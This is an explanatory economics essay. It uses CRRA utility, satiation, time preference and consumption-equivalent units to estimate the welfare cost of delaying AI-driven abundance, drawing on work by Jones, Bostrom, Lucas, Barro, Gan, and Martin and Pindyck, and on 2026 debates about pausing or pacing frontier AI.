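# How Diminishing Marginal Utility and Satiation Lower the Welfare Cost of Delaying Abundance

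## Why a loss of output is not an equal loss of welfare

The welfare cost of delaying abundance is the harm to people's lives when a large rise in living standards arrives later than it could have. It differs from the loss of output, which counts the goods and services that people go without in the meantime. The difference matters in debates about whether to slow down advanced AI, which might raise output many times over. Economists generally hold that an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. If they are right, the loss of welfare may be a small fraction of what the output figure suggests, because most of the output lost to a delay would have gone to people who were already rich by then.

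Suppose AI would multiply everyone's consumption by 100 (this multiple is the income leap, M), and a government delays this by one year. Each person spends that year at today's level of consumption instead of 100 times that level, and so forgoes 99 years' worth of today's consumption. Someone who goes a year without pay forgoes one year's worth. Yet few people would call the delay 99 times as bad, and many would call it the milder of the two. A year without pay can mean debt or the loss of a home, while a year of delay means living one more year as people do now.

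### What an extra dollar is worth

Utility is a number that represents how good a person's situation is for them. Here it mostly measures how good a year is at a given level of consumption. Marginal utility is the gain in utility from a little more consumption, and diminishing marginal utility means that this gain shrinks as consumption rises.

The national accounts record an extra $1,000 of output as the same amount whoever spends it, but its value to that person depends on how much they already spend. A person who lives alone and spends $40,000 a year might use it for a holiday. That level of spending is about the US average in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), an economist's model of how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. If the same person had only $4,000 a year, nearly all of it would go on food and a room, and another $1,000 could mean heating through the winter or treatment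 for a bad tooth. At $4 million a year, $1,000 is about two hours' spending, and the person might not notice it.

Curvature, written γ, says how fast marginal utility falls: it is the percentage fall when consumption rises by 1 percent. Other authors write η, θ or μ, and call it the elasticity of marginal utility or relative risk aversion. (The second name comes from gambling. A person with high curvature turns down an even bet of $10,000, because losing the money would hurt more than winning it would help.)

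Most calculations use CRRA utility, short for "constant relative risk aversion", the family of functions in which γ is the same at every level of consumption. In Jones the formula is:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), when γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c, when γ = 1

Here c is consumption and log is the natural logarithm. The constant ū sets how good being alive is compared with being dead, and it cancels out of any comparison between two levels of consumption. When γ = 1, utility is logarithmic and every doubling of consumption adds the same utility, so a hundredfold increase adds about 6.6 times as much as one doubling.

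Marginal utility in this family is c^(−γ), so a tenfold rise in income multiplies the value of an extra dollar by 10^(−γ). The dollar is worth as much as before if γ = 0, a tenth as much if γ = 1, a hundredth if γ = 2 and a thousandth if γ = 3. The table applies this to the household, with the value of an extra dollar at $40,000 a year set to 1.

| γ | Extra dollar at $4,000 | At $40,000 | At $4 million | Gain from $40,000 to $4 million, as a multiple of the gain from $4,000 to $40,000 |
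|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 110 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1/100 | 2 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 1/10,000 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 1/1,000,000 | 0.01 |

The row for γ = 0 repeats the output arithmetic from the puzzle. Every dollar counts equally, so the possible future rise from $40,000 to $4 million counts for far more than the past rise from $4,000 to $40,000. With log utility, the future rise counts twice as much as the past one, because it consists of two tenfold increases instead of one. With γ = 2, the past rise did about nine times as much good as the future one could do. Much of the disagreement about how much welfare delay would lose is about which row is nearest the truth. The table also uses a single value of γ for the whole range from $4,000 to $4 million, which keeps the formula simple but may be wrong.

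### Diminishing utility, a ceiling and satiation

Diminishing marginal utility does not imply that total utility has an upper limit. Under log utility, for example, each extra dollar of consumption adds less utility than the one before, but total utility still grows without bound as consumption grows.

When γ is greater than 1, CRRA utility has a ceiling, ū, that no amount of consumption can exceed. That ceiling may be close to the utility of an average American today. A year of life in the United States is worth roughly $250,000 by the usual valuations, or about six years of average consumption, so Jones sets the utility of an average American year at 6 and the utility of being dead at 0. With γ = 2, the ceiling is then 7. On those numbers, infinite consumption would make a year of life only one sixth better than it is today. But utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero,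 as it also does under log utility. This is one reason a year with no pay and no savings can be so much worse than a year of waiting to get rich.

Satiation is a stronger claim than a ceiling on utility. It means that beyond some point, more consumption adds nothing, or almost nothing, to utility. With γ = 2, utility is bounded, but a billionaire's extra dollar still increases utility very slightly.

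For very large leaps in consumption, whether utility has a ceiling matters far more than whether people ever reach it. If the household became satiated at $400,000 a year, a tenfold leap and a hundredfold leap would be equally good for it. With γ = 2 and no satiation, the two leaps are still nearly equal, since the tenfold leap delivers 90 percent of all the utility that consumption could still add and the hundredfold leap delivers 99 percent. With log utility, which has no ceiling, the hundredfold leap is worth twice the tenfold leap, and a millionfold leap would be worth three times the hundredfold.

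A similar-looking result has a cause other than satiation. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models when people alive today should want superintelligent AI launched, given that waiting makes it safer but some of them die in the meantime. Making life after the launch 1,000 or 10,000 times better than life now, rather than improving it more modestly, hardly changes the best date. The model counts the full improvement as a gain in welfare, with no satiation. Once the improvement is large enough, the best date depends almost entirely on how waiting affects people's chance of living to enjoy it, and a still larger improvement does not change that effect.

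### Arriving later and never arriving

If abundance arrives a year late but is otherwise unchanged, someone with 40 years left to live enjoys it for 39 years instead of 40. If it never arrives, that person loses all 40 years, so the permanent loss is 40 times as bad as the one-year delay. This ratio is the same at every value of γ, because curvature changes how much each year of abundance is worth but not the number of years. Showing that it would be terrible to forgo abundance permanently therefore does little to show how bad a one-year delay would be.

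People disagree about whether a pause in AI development would only be a delay or could become permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy argues that investors' momentum drives AI in the short run, and that a pause would break it and probably lead to an "AI winter" in which progress relied only on the steady improvement of computer chips. But in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), on the same forum, Katja Grace argues that the risk of a very long stop is low because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. Grace seems right that a permanent stop is unlikely, since continued improvement in chips suggests that abundance would still arrive, only late. Even a small risk can matter, though. If a one-year pause carried a 5 percent risk of becoming permanent, its expected cost to the person with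 40 years left would be almost three years of abundance instead of one. An honest estimate counts that risk separately from the cost of delay.

A delay is a permanent loss for people who die while they wait. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Some of those people might have lived if better medicine had come sooner. They lose years of life, and diminishing marginal utility of consumption does not make that loss smaller.

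### Two reasons to count the future for less

Pure time preference means giving less weight to utility only because it comes later. Bostrom's model accounts separately for the risk of dying before one can enjoy a postponed benefit.

People who expect to be richer have another reason to value future dollars less, even if they care about next year exactly as much as this one. US living standards have grown by about 2 percent a year for the past 150 years. With γ = 1, growth at that pace makes a dollar worth about 2 percent less each year; with γ = 2, about 4 percent. Economists add the two reasons together in the Ramsey rule:

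r = ρ + γg

where r is the discount rate for consumption, ρ is pure time preference and g is the growth rate of consumption.

A large jump in income makes the growth term in the discount rate very large. If income rises a hundredfold and γ = 1, an extra dollar adds a hundredth as much utility as before, even if the rise happens overnight. A calculation in units of utility already includes this effect. Market interest rates reflect expected growth as well as impatience, so discounting utility at a market rate counts the same enrichment twice. The correct rate for discounting utility is ρ alone.

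Pure time preference has little effect on the welfare cost of a one-year delay that starts now, because the lost year is the coming one. It matters more if the leap is distant. At 3 percent a year, delaying a leap due in 20 years counts a little over half as much as delaying one due now. The largest effect is on permanent loss. If ρ is the rate of pure time preference, a constant yearly gain that lasts forever is worth 1/ρ years of that gain, which is 33 years at 3 percent and 100 years at 1 percent. A high ρ therefore narrows the gap between the cost of delaying the gain and the cost of never getting it.

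### Why the question is live in late 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Within days, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded with *How to pace the US frontier*. Its options range from a temporary pause on improving the most capable models to a cap on the existential risk that a company may run each month.

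Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time well. The same essay lists the benefits at stake in waiting: cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, much faster growth and "a world of abundance". By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because of those benefits, but still wanted to slow down.

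Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants to go further. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He expects a much shorter delay from one of Amodei's proposals, which would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. His median estimate is that this would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The delays under discussion range from a few months to many years, so the same welfare loss per year of delay would lead to very different total losses.

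The usual reply is that waiting also harms people. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide when to have a risky operation, knowing that delay is also dangerous. This reply is correct, but it groups lives with wealth, and only wealth is subject to diminishing marginal utility. Few people have tried to estimate the benefits year by year. Charlie Guthmann (2026) raised the question in September in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* and said he had not seen great analysis of it. Economists have begun to model pacing, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), for instance, reports the loss in terms of AI services to customers and does not weigh it against the catastrophe risk.

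An estimate of the welfare cost needs these steps:

1. Fix the size of the leap and the length of the delay, and calculate the utility that people lose while they wait.
2. Turn that utility into a unit that people can judge, such as a percentage cut in one year's consumption.
3. Find a plausible range for γ from evidence.
4. Decide whether γ should describe how people behave or express an ethical judgement about whose gains matter more.
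5. Ask whether consumption stops mattering at some level, and whether new products would raise that level.
6. Set the loss against any reduction in extinction risk that the delay buys, allowing for the greater value that richer people place on safety.
7. Add the years of life that people lose if better medicine comes later.
8. Count the global poor separately, because an average hides those to whom extra consumption matters most.
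9. Combine the parts, then vary the assumptions to find out which of them the answer depends on.

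## Calculating the cost of one year's delay

Start with the simplest case. Abundance could arrive today and multiply everyone's consumption from c to Mc, but it arrives a year from now instead, and nothing else changes. Each person spends a year at c that they could have spent at Mc, and so loses

u(Mc) − u(c)

Utility has no natural unit, so this number is hard to interpret on its own. One option is to divide it by marginal utility times consumption, u′(c)c, which is what a year's consumption would be worth if every dollar counted as much as the last one. The result is the loss in years of today's consumption. Jones makes the same division to value a year of life.

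With CRRA utility the constant ū cancels, which leaves

u(Mc) − u(c) = c^(1−γ) × (M^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

Since u′(c) is c^(−γ), the divisor u′(c)c is c^(1−γ), and c cancels as well. The loss L, in years of today's consumption, is then

L = (1 − M^(1−γ)) / (γ − 1), when γ is not 1

L = ln M, when γ = 1

| γ | Loss if M = 10 | Loss if M = 100 | Limit as M grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (output) | 9 | 99 | none |
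| 1 | 2.30 | 4.61 | none |
| 1.5 | 1.37 | 1.80 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For a hundredfold increase in consumption, the welfare loss from a year's delay is about a twentieth of the output loss with log utility and about a hundredth with γ = 2. Initial consumption, c, cancels out, so households on $20,000 and $200,000 lose the same amount, measured in years of their own consumption.

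Development economists value cash transfers to poor households in the same way, as the difference between two CRRA utilities. A year's delay in effect withholds a very large transfer. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of function can matter. It considers a hypothetical anti-poverty programme in Ethiopia that can spend money either on better data about who is poor or on reaching more households. Replacing a measure that jumped at the poverty line with CRRA utility reversed the ranking, making better data much more valuable than reaching more households.

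### Why a tenfold bigger leap can cost almost nothing extra

The last rows of the table hardly change between M = 10 and M = 100 because each tenfold step in the leap adds 10^(1−γ) times as much welfare as the one before. Each step contains ten times as many dollars, but each dollar is worth only 10^(−γ) as much.

With γ = 1 the two effects cancel and every tenfold step adds 2.30. With γ = 1.5 the first three steps add 1.37, 0.43 and 0.14. With γ = 2 they add 0.90, 0.09 and 0.009, and with γ = 3 the first step adds 0.495 and the second only 0.005. Whenever γ is above 1, the steps have a finite sum of 1/(γ − 1), so the welfare lost to a year's delay cannot exceed that amount, however large the leap.

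If γ = 2, the loss from a year's delay depends little on whether AI will make people ten times richer or a thousand times richer. Moving from the lower forecast to the higher one raises the loss by 11 percent, whereas with log utility it triples the loss.

Uncertainty about M also matters. Suppose AI is equally likely to multiply consumption by 10 or by 1,000. The number to put into the formula is the certainty equivalent, meaning the guaranteed multiple that would be exactly as good as the gamble. It equals the average of the two, 505, only if γ = 0. The general formula in *Why wait?* (2026), a paper on decisions over time in biology, economics and machine learning, gives 100 with log utility, about 20 with γ = 2 and about 14 with γ = 3. If forecasts of M follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the certainty equivalent under log utility is the median. Using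 the mean instead would overstate the loss from waiting, because a few very high forecasts pull the mean up.

### An equally bad cut in this year's spending

The figure of "0.99 years of today's consumption" values each dollar at today's marginal utility, which is accurate only for small cuts. With γ = 2, a loss of 0.99 is about as bad as a 10 percent cut in spending that lasts nine years. Going without everything for a year would be far worse, because zero consumption is infinitely bad in the CRRA family when γ is 1 or more.

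A comparison that people can judge more directly is a single cut, lasting one year, that hurts exactly as much as the delay. If s is the share of consumption that people give up, then

u(c) − u((1 − s)c) = u(Mc) − u(c)

The solution is s = 1 − 1/M when γ = 1. When γ is greater than 1 it is

s = 1 − (2 − M^(1−γ))^(−1/(γ−1))

For a hundredfold leap this gives:

| γ | Equally bad one-year cut | What a $40,000 household would live on |
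|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | $400 |
| 1.5 | 72% | $11,100 |
| 2 | 50% | $20,100 |
| 3 | 29% | $28,300 |

For a tenfold leap, the cuts are 90, 65, 47 and 29 percent. There is no row for γ = 0 because people can give up at most all of their consumption, and the loss is 99 times that by the output figure.

The first row is hard to believe. Log utility treats equal ratios as equally important, so missing a hundredfold rise for a year is as bad as suffering a hundredfold fall for a year. Anyone who would rather wait a year for riches than live for a year on $400 is not using log utility over this range, and within the CRRA family must have γ above 1. (This is only a thought experiment, and there is better evidence about γ.)

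A bounded loss can still be large. With γ = 2, a year's delay is as bad as halving everyone's spending for a year. The loss is starker when expressed in lives. Jones bases his value of a life-year on the usual valuation of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. At six years of consumption per life-year, a loss of 0.99 years of consumption for each of a million people equals about 165,000 life-years, or some 4,100 deaths at the age of 40. This estimate covers only lost consumption and excludes deaths that better medicine would have prevented.

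### Growth while waiting, slow arrival and longer delays

Ordinary economic growth continues during a delay. At 2 percent a year, average consumption in the waiting year is about 1 percent higher than today's, which lowers the loss with γ = 2 from 0.99 to 0.98 years of consumption. Growth matters a little more over ten years. If abundance means 100 times today's consumption whenever it arrives, the loss from a ten-year delay is 9.0 years of consumption instead of 9.9 with γ = 2, and 45.1 instead of 46.1 with log utility.

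*'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden 2024), a forum post that extends Jones's model, includes this background growth in its estimate for a six-month pause. It assumes that AI, while it runs, brings 30 percent annual growth and a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, and that the pause lowers that risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. Depending on the assumptions, the pause's effect on the discounted value of the whole future ranges from a loss of about 0.4 percent to a gain of 3.27 percent. These figures already include the safety benefit, so they cannot be compared with the table above. They also look small because they are percentages of such a large total. At a discount rate of 2 percent, an unchanging future is worth 50 years like this one, and 0.4 percent of that is more than two months of life.

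Abundance might also build up over decades instead of arriving at once, but this changes the total less than one might expect. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* shows that moving a whole path of progress earlier by a short time is worth roughly the length of the shift multiplied by the difference between the final and present levels of value, whatever the shape of the path between them. A one-year delay has the opposite effect, because it adds a year at today's level and removes a year at the final level.

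Suppose consumption rises a hundredfold over 20 years, or about 26 percent a year. If the whole path starts a year late, consumption stays a year behind throughout the rise. The yearly losses add up to u(100c) − u(c), the same total as for a sudden leap, but spread over 20 years. With log utility the loss is the same each year, while with γ = 2 half of the total falls in the first three years. Someone with only ten years to live sees at most a tenfold rise and so loses less. The loss falls from 4.61 to 2.30 with log utility, but only from 0.99 to 0.90 with γ = 2. If consumption keeps growing after the leap, M should be the whole rise in consumption by the end of the person's life.

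The formula assumes that waiting does not change how long people, or humanity, last. That is a reasonable starting point for one person's lifespan, but it may not hold for humanity. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) points out that if progress eventually causes extinction, for example through some future weapon, then speeding it up brings extinction closer. It compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. A one-year delay would then add a year at today's quality and take nothing away. On Jones's numbers, and counting future people fully, that is a gain of six years of consumption per person, where the formula shows a loss of 0.99. The essay does not try to settle whether humanity's end is more likely to be brought on by progress or to come at a date that progress does not affect.

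The loss from a delay of several years is the one-year loss times the number of years, minus the small correction for growth. With γ = 2, a five-year delay is as bad as halving consumption for five years, but imposing the same loss in a single year would take an 83 percent cut. For delays shorter than a year, the loss shrinks in proportion to the delay. If a hundredfold leap were delayed by three and a half to five months, which is how long Lifland expects one of Amodei's proposals to delay white-collar automation, the loss would be about 0.3 to 0.4 years of consumption with γ = 2 and 1.3 to 1.9 with log utility.

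### What impatience changes

Houlden attributes the cost of his pause to discounting, but the pause would have a cost even without discounting, because people would still spend six months poorer than they could have been.

Pure time preference hardly affects the cost of a one-year delay that starts now, but it matters more when some of the loss comes later. Discounting at 3 percent a year lowers the cost of the ten-year delay with γ = 2 from 9.9 to about 8.6 years of consumption, ignoring growth. With the gradual 20-year rise, it lowers the cost of a one-year delay from 4.6 to 3.5 years under log utility, because the losses are spread evenly over two decades. With γ = 2, the cost falls only from 0.99 to 0.88 years, because most of the loss comes early.

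A higher discount rate can favour launching superintelligence either later or sooner. In the part of Bostrom's model where superintelligence only lengthens life, a higher rate always favours launching later, because most of the extra years are far away and the risk of dying in the launch is near. If life after the launch is also much better, impatience becomes a reason against waiting too, and if the improvement is large enough, a higher rate favours launching sooner.

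In one of Bostrom's cases, life after the launch is twice as good as life now. Consumption alone could not achieve this with Jones's numbers and γ = 2, because it could raise the value of a year to at most a sixth above its level today. With log utility, consumption would have to grow about 400-fold to double that value. So if life is to become twice as good, most of the improvement probably has to come from health and other things that the consumption formula leaves out.

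### What a pause would cost AI's customers

Gan asks more narrowly how much the customers of a leading AI lab would lose if the lab slowed down to make its models safer. In his model, the lab divides its computing power among serving customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. If the lab doesn't slow down, it reaches AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks 18 months later. Computing power doubles every six months, and the quality of service per unit of computing power rises tenfold over the 18 months. Several of these inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, others are Gan's own illustrations, and none is an estimate.

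The value customers receive each month is the square root of the product of service quality and the computing power that serves them. Four times as much service is therefore worth twice as much. This function has the same curvature as CRRA utility with γ = 0.5, which is less curved than log utility and has no upper bound. With γ = 0.5, the delay formula would put the loss from a hundredfold leap at 18 years of consumption. Gan adds up the monthly values over five years, discounted at 3 percent a year, and reports how far each policy falls short of the full-speed total.

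In the policies he evaluates, the lab stops improving its models and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development path, delayed by the length of the stop. Computing power quadruples in a year, so after a one-year stop the same research needs an eighth of the lab's computing power instead of half. The aim is to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without delaying any advance by more than a year.

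In the most cautious version, the lab stops for a year and then gives all the spare computing power to safety research. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of five-year service value. This version keeps the risk below the ceiling even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. If regulators can rule out productivity below the assumed level, the lab can stop for seven and a half months and then give customers 39 percent of its computing power, which reduces their loss to 4.1 percent.

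Customers who go 30 months without service lose only 13 percent of five-year value because the value of service grows so quickly. At full speed, five years of service are worth 13.65 times as much as the first two. Over those first two years, customers lose everything under the cautious policy and 52 percent under the policy with the smaller loss. The result also depends on how fast AI develops. If the full-speed path takes 36 months instead of 18, customers lose 43 percent of five-year value under the cautious policy, because they wait 48 months out of 60.

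More curvature would make these percentages larger, because it would shrink the value of the plentiful later years relative to the lean early ones, when customers go without. In the delay formula, however, more curvature lowers the loss, because the loss is measured against today's consumption rather than a much richer future. With log utility, a single month without AI service would be infinitely bad, which makes no sense for customers who still have food, homes and everything else they buy. Gan's percentages measure a loss of AI services, not a percentage loss of welfare.

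In his model, a pause and the delay it causes can also differ in length. Computing power keeps accumulating during a pause, so a lab that then devotes its usual share of it to research can partly catch up. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start makes the final milestone only 5.2 months late, although advances soon after the pause arrive almost a full year late. The delay formula should use the delay in reaching whatever makes people richer.

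Gan treats the lost services as an opportunity cost and does not weight them by the chance that anyone survives to use them. Combining this cost with the risk of catastrophe would require a value for survival, measured in units of AI service, and his model does not include one.

A rough calculation suggests that the answer would depend heavily on the risk. In the scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed and 8 percent under the 4.1 percent policy. If a catastrophe ended all service, customers could expect about 25 percent of the full five-year value at full speed and 88 percent under the slower policy. But Gan notes that the median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent. If the full-speed risk were 5 percent and the policy reduced it in the same proportion, the two options would have about the same expected value, even with a catastrophe counted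 only as a loss of AI services.

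## Choosing the unit: lessons from business cycles and rare disasters

The delay formula gives the loss in years of today's consumption. Macroeconomists more often state a loss as the share of consumption that people would give up every year, forever, to avoid it. Both are consumption-equivalents, meaning the change in consumption, over a stated period and from a stated level, that would be exactly as good or bad as the event. The choice of level matters little when an event moves consumption by only a few percent, but it matters enormously for a hundredfold leap. As curvature rises, the loss from delaying the leap falls when measured in today's consumption and rises when measured in the consumption of the abundant future.

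### What it would be worth to end recessions

The economist Robert Lucas, in *Macroeconomic Priorities*, his 2003 presidential address to the American Economic Association, returned to a calculation he had first published in 1987. He imagines a consumer whose spending grows along a trend but fluctuates around it. Suppose the fluctuations magically stopped and average spending stayed the same. What percentage rise in consumption, in every year and in good times and bad, would have been just as welcome? With CRRA utility the answer is approximately

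½γσ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of consumption around its trend, or roughly the typical percentage gap between the two.

Fluctuations lower welfare because a drop in spending hurts more than an equal rise helps. Suppose a household spends $41,280 in half of all years and $38,720 in the other half, 3.2 percent above and below $40,000. With log utility, this is as good as steady spending of about $39,980 a year, so the swings cost the household about $20 a year. Doubling the swings would quadruple the cost, because it is proportional to σ².

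Lucas estimated σ at 3.2 percent for the United States from 1947 to 2001. With log utility, ending all fluctuations would therefore be worth 0.05 percent of consumption. Even with γ = 4, the highest value Lucas reports economists using, it would be worth only 0.2 percent.

Lucas compares this with the gains from other policies, measured in the same unit. Ending 10 percent inflation is worth about 1 percent of income, and abolishing taxes on capital income is worth 2 to 4 percent of consumption. Adopting American tax rates would give French households a gain equivalent to 20 percent of consumption. In the 1987 calculation, people needed about 20 percent more consumption forever to accept growth of 2 percent a year instead of 3, some 400 times the cost of fluctuations. A one-year halt to ordinary growth of 2 percent would leave consumption about 2 percent lower in every later year. This loss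 is the same at every value of γ and is 40 times the cost of business cycles.

Many economists have doubted that recessions matter so little. Barlevy (2005) explains that Lucas reasoned that people mind fluctuations mainly because they affect consumption, which he measured with national totals. But one household's bad year often coincides with another's good one, so total consumption is much steadier than that of individual households. In *On the Welfare Cost of Consumption Fluctuations*, Hai, Krueger and Postlewaite estimate that the welfare cost of fluctuations in household consumption is 11.9 percent of permanent consumption, or 13.6 percent if they ignore the pleasure people take in remembering past spending. Most of that cost would remain if recessions ended. In one simulation that Lucas reviews, ending the business cycle is worth 0.1 percent of consumption on average and 4 percent to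 unemployed people with little wealth, while a large group in the middle loses.

The University of Texas at Austin's *What Would You Pay to Eliminate Business Cycles or Inflation* (2025) reports a survey in which people were willing to give up 5 to 6 percent of their lifetime consumption to end economic ups and downs. Lucas's formula gives 5 percent for US fluctuations only if γ is about 100. Lucas points out that nobody has found such values in people's choice of insurance deductibles or in the extra pay for risky jobs. The respondents were probably thinking of other effects of recessions, such as the risk of losing their jobs, so the survey is weak evidence about curvature.

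### Disasters and bonanzas

Lucas's data come from a calm half-century. In *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs*, Barro (2007) counted every fall of at least 15 percent in output per person in 35 countries over the whole twentieth century. He found 60, mostly during the world wars and the Great Depression. That puts the chance of a disaster in any one country at 1.7 percent a year. The falls ranged from 15 to 64 percent and averaged 29 percent.

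To value the risk, Barro uses preferences that separate people's dislike of risk from their willingness to shift consumption over time. He sets risk aversion at 4, because with much lower values his model cannot explain why shares have earned so much more than safe assets. On these assumptions, people would give up 24 percent of output every year to remove all risk of disaster, if average growth stayed the same. They would give up 1.65 percent to remove ordinary fluctuations.

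That second figure is far above Lucas's, mainly because Barro treats shocks as permanent. In Lucas's model, consumption returns to its trend after a bad year, but in Barro's it starts the next year from the lower level, so uncertainty builds up over time. The welfare cost is then roughly ½γσ² multiplied by 20.7, the ratio of share prices to dividends in the model. With Barro's σ of 2 percent, the multiplication raises the cost from 0.08 percent to about 1.65 percent.

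The value of removing disasters rises with curvature, from 4.6 percent of output at γ = 1 to 11.8 percent at γ = 3 and 24 percent at γ = 4, because a disaster pushes people down to levels of consumption where each dollar matters more. In the delay formula, more curvature means a smaller loss, since the delayed dollars would have mattered less. Barro leaves "rare bonanzas" out of his model because, with substantial risk aversion, they count for much less than disasters do.

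Choosing the unit amounts to choosing between today's standards and those of people for whom abundance was normal. An income leap from AI would be a bonanza by today's standards, but people used to abundance would see a year at today's consumption as a 99 percent collapse, much deeper than any of Barro's disasters.

### Why percentages do not add up

Consumption-equivalents also don't add up across separate losses, as Martin and Pindyck (2015) show with a simple case in *Averting Catastrophes*. Two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date, and each will halve consumption. People give present and future utility equal weight, and γ = 2. They would give up 40 percent of consumption, both now and later, to avert one catastrophe if the other will still happen. They would give up 60 percent to avert both, which is less than the 80 percent we get by adding the values for averting each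 one alone.

Suppose averting each catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption. Each project looks worthwhile by itself, since people would give up 40 percent to avert either catastrophe alone. But once they have given up 40 percent for the first, they would give up only a third of what remains for the second, which is less than it costs. The best policy is to avert one catastrophe and accept the other.

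Averting several disasters together can be worth much less than the sum of the values of averting each one alone. Martin and Pindyck apply a fuller model to seven threats, including a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism and climate catastrophe, using inputs they call speculative. With γ = 2, the separate values sum to 46 percent of consumption, but averting all seven together is worth 34 percent. With γ = 4, those figures are 91 percent and 44 percent.

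In their fuller model, benefits do add up after a conversion back towards utility. If w is the share of consumption that people would give up to avert a catastrophe, the quantity to add is

(1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1

Costs multiply rather than add, because each new sacrifice comes out of a smaller income. Log utility is an exception because a 1 percent cut in income takes away the same utility at every income level, so one can judge each project on its own by asking whether its benefit exceeds its cost.

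### Deaths as lost consumption

Some catastrophes kill people and leave the survivors about as rich as before. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, convert such deaths into lost consumption. They base the conversion on what people will pay to reduce small risks of dying, because treating a death as a fall in consumption to zero would make it infinitely bad when γ is above 1. Typical estimates value a life at about seven times lifetime consumption. With γ = 2, a death is then as bad as an 88 percent cut in the consumption of the person who dies.

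If 5 percent of the population died, roughly the toll of the 1918 influenza in Europe and the United States, the loss would be as bad as a 26 percent cut in everyone's consumption with γ = 2, but only a 21 percent cut with γ = 4. The number of deaths and the value of each life are the same in both cases. The equivalent cut is smaller with γ = 4 because, when utility is more curved, a smaller cut in consumption does as much harm.

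Martin and Pindyck estimate that, with γ = 3, people would permanently give up around 10 percent of consumption to eliminate the risk of pandemics that occur every 50 years on average and kill about 4 percent of the population. If pandemics were twice as frequent, the figure would be 18 percent, though this calculation also assumes a greater risk of economic disasters. About two-fifths of the lower figure arises only because people also face economic disasters, which would leave them poorer and make any further sacrifice more painful.

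These numbers depend on extending a valuation of small risks to mass death. Applied to every American, that valuation totals about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of US output over the next 40 years. Martin and Pindyck accept that it overstates what society would pay to save large numbers of lives. But even when they value a life at only two or three times lifetime consumption, they find that removing the risk of pandemics is worth 4 to 9 percent of consumption.

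### One delay, two answers

To state the cost of delay in the macroeconomists' unit, suppose that abundance could begin now and last for ever, but a delay of D years intervenes. People discount utility at a rate of pure time preference ρ. The years of waiting then carry a share a of the total weight that people give to all future years, where

a = 1 − e^(−ρD)

For a one-year delay and a rate of 1 percent, a is 0.00995, or almost exactly 1 percent.

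Let λ be the share of abundant consumption that people would give up in every year, starting now, to avoid the delay. At that point a reduced abundance without delay is exactly as good as full abundance after the delay:

u((1 − λ)Mc) = a × u(c) + (1 − a) × u(Mc)

Putting in CRRA utility and dividing both sides by the utility of Mc gives

(1 − λ)^(1−γ) = 1 + a(M^(γ−1) − 1), when γ is not 1

λ = 1 − M^(−a), when γ = 1

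The same loss can also take the form of a permanent cut in today's consumption, for people who would otherwise stay at today's level for ever. If κ is the size of that cut, then

(1 − κ)^(1−γ) = 1 + a(1 − M^(1−γ)), when γ is not 1

and with log utility κ equals λ. For a hundredfold leap, a one-year delay and 1 percent time preference, the results are:

| γ | Equally bad permanent cut in today's consumption | Equally bad permanent cut in abundant consumption | What a household due to receive $4 million a year would live on after the second cut |
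|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% | 1.0% | $3.96 million |
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% | $3.82 million |
| 1.5 | 1.8% | 15.8% | $3.37 million |
| 2 | 1.0% | 49.6% | $2.02 million |
| 3 | 0.5% | 90.0% | $399,000 |

Each row describes a single loss of utility in two ways. The two percentages move in opposite directions because, when γ is above 1, losing 1 percent of abundant consumption lowers utility less than losing 1 percent of today's. The first loss is M^(1−γ) times the second, or a hundredth as large with γ = 2 and a ten-thousandth as large with γ = 3. People would therefore have to give up a much larger percentage of abundant consumption than of today's to lose as much utility as they lose by waiting a year. With γ = 0, 1 percent of abundant consumption is worth 100 times as much utility as 1 percent of today's, and with log utility the two percentages are equal.

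The row for γ = 2 shows how misleading a bare percentage can be. The delay is as bad as halving today's spending for one year, and also as bad as halving abundant spending forever. For the $40,000 household, that means losing about $20,000 once, or about $2 million every year from the arrival of abundance on. With the same utility function and discount rate, someone could say the delay costs 1 percent of consumption to make it sound trivial, or 50 percent to make it sound ruinous.

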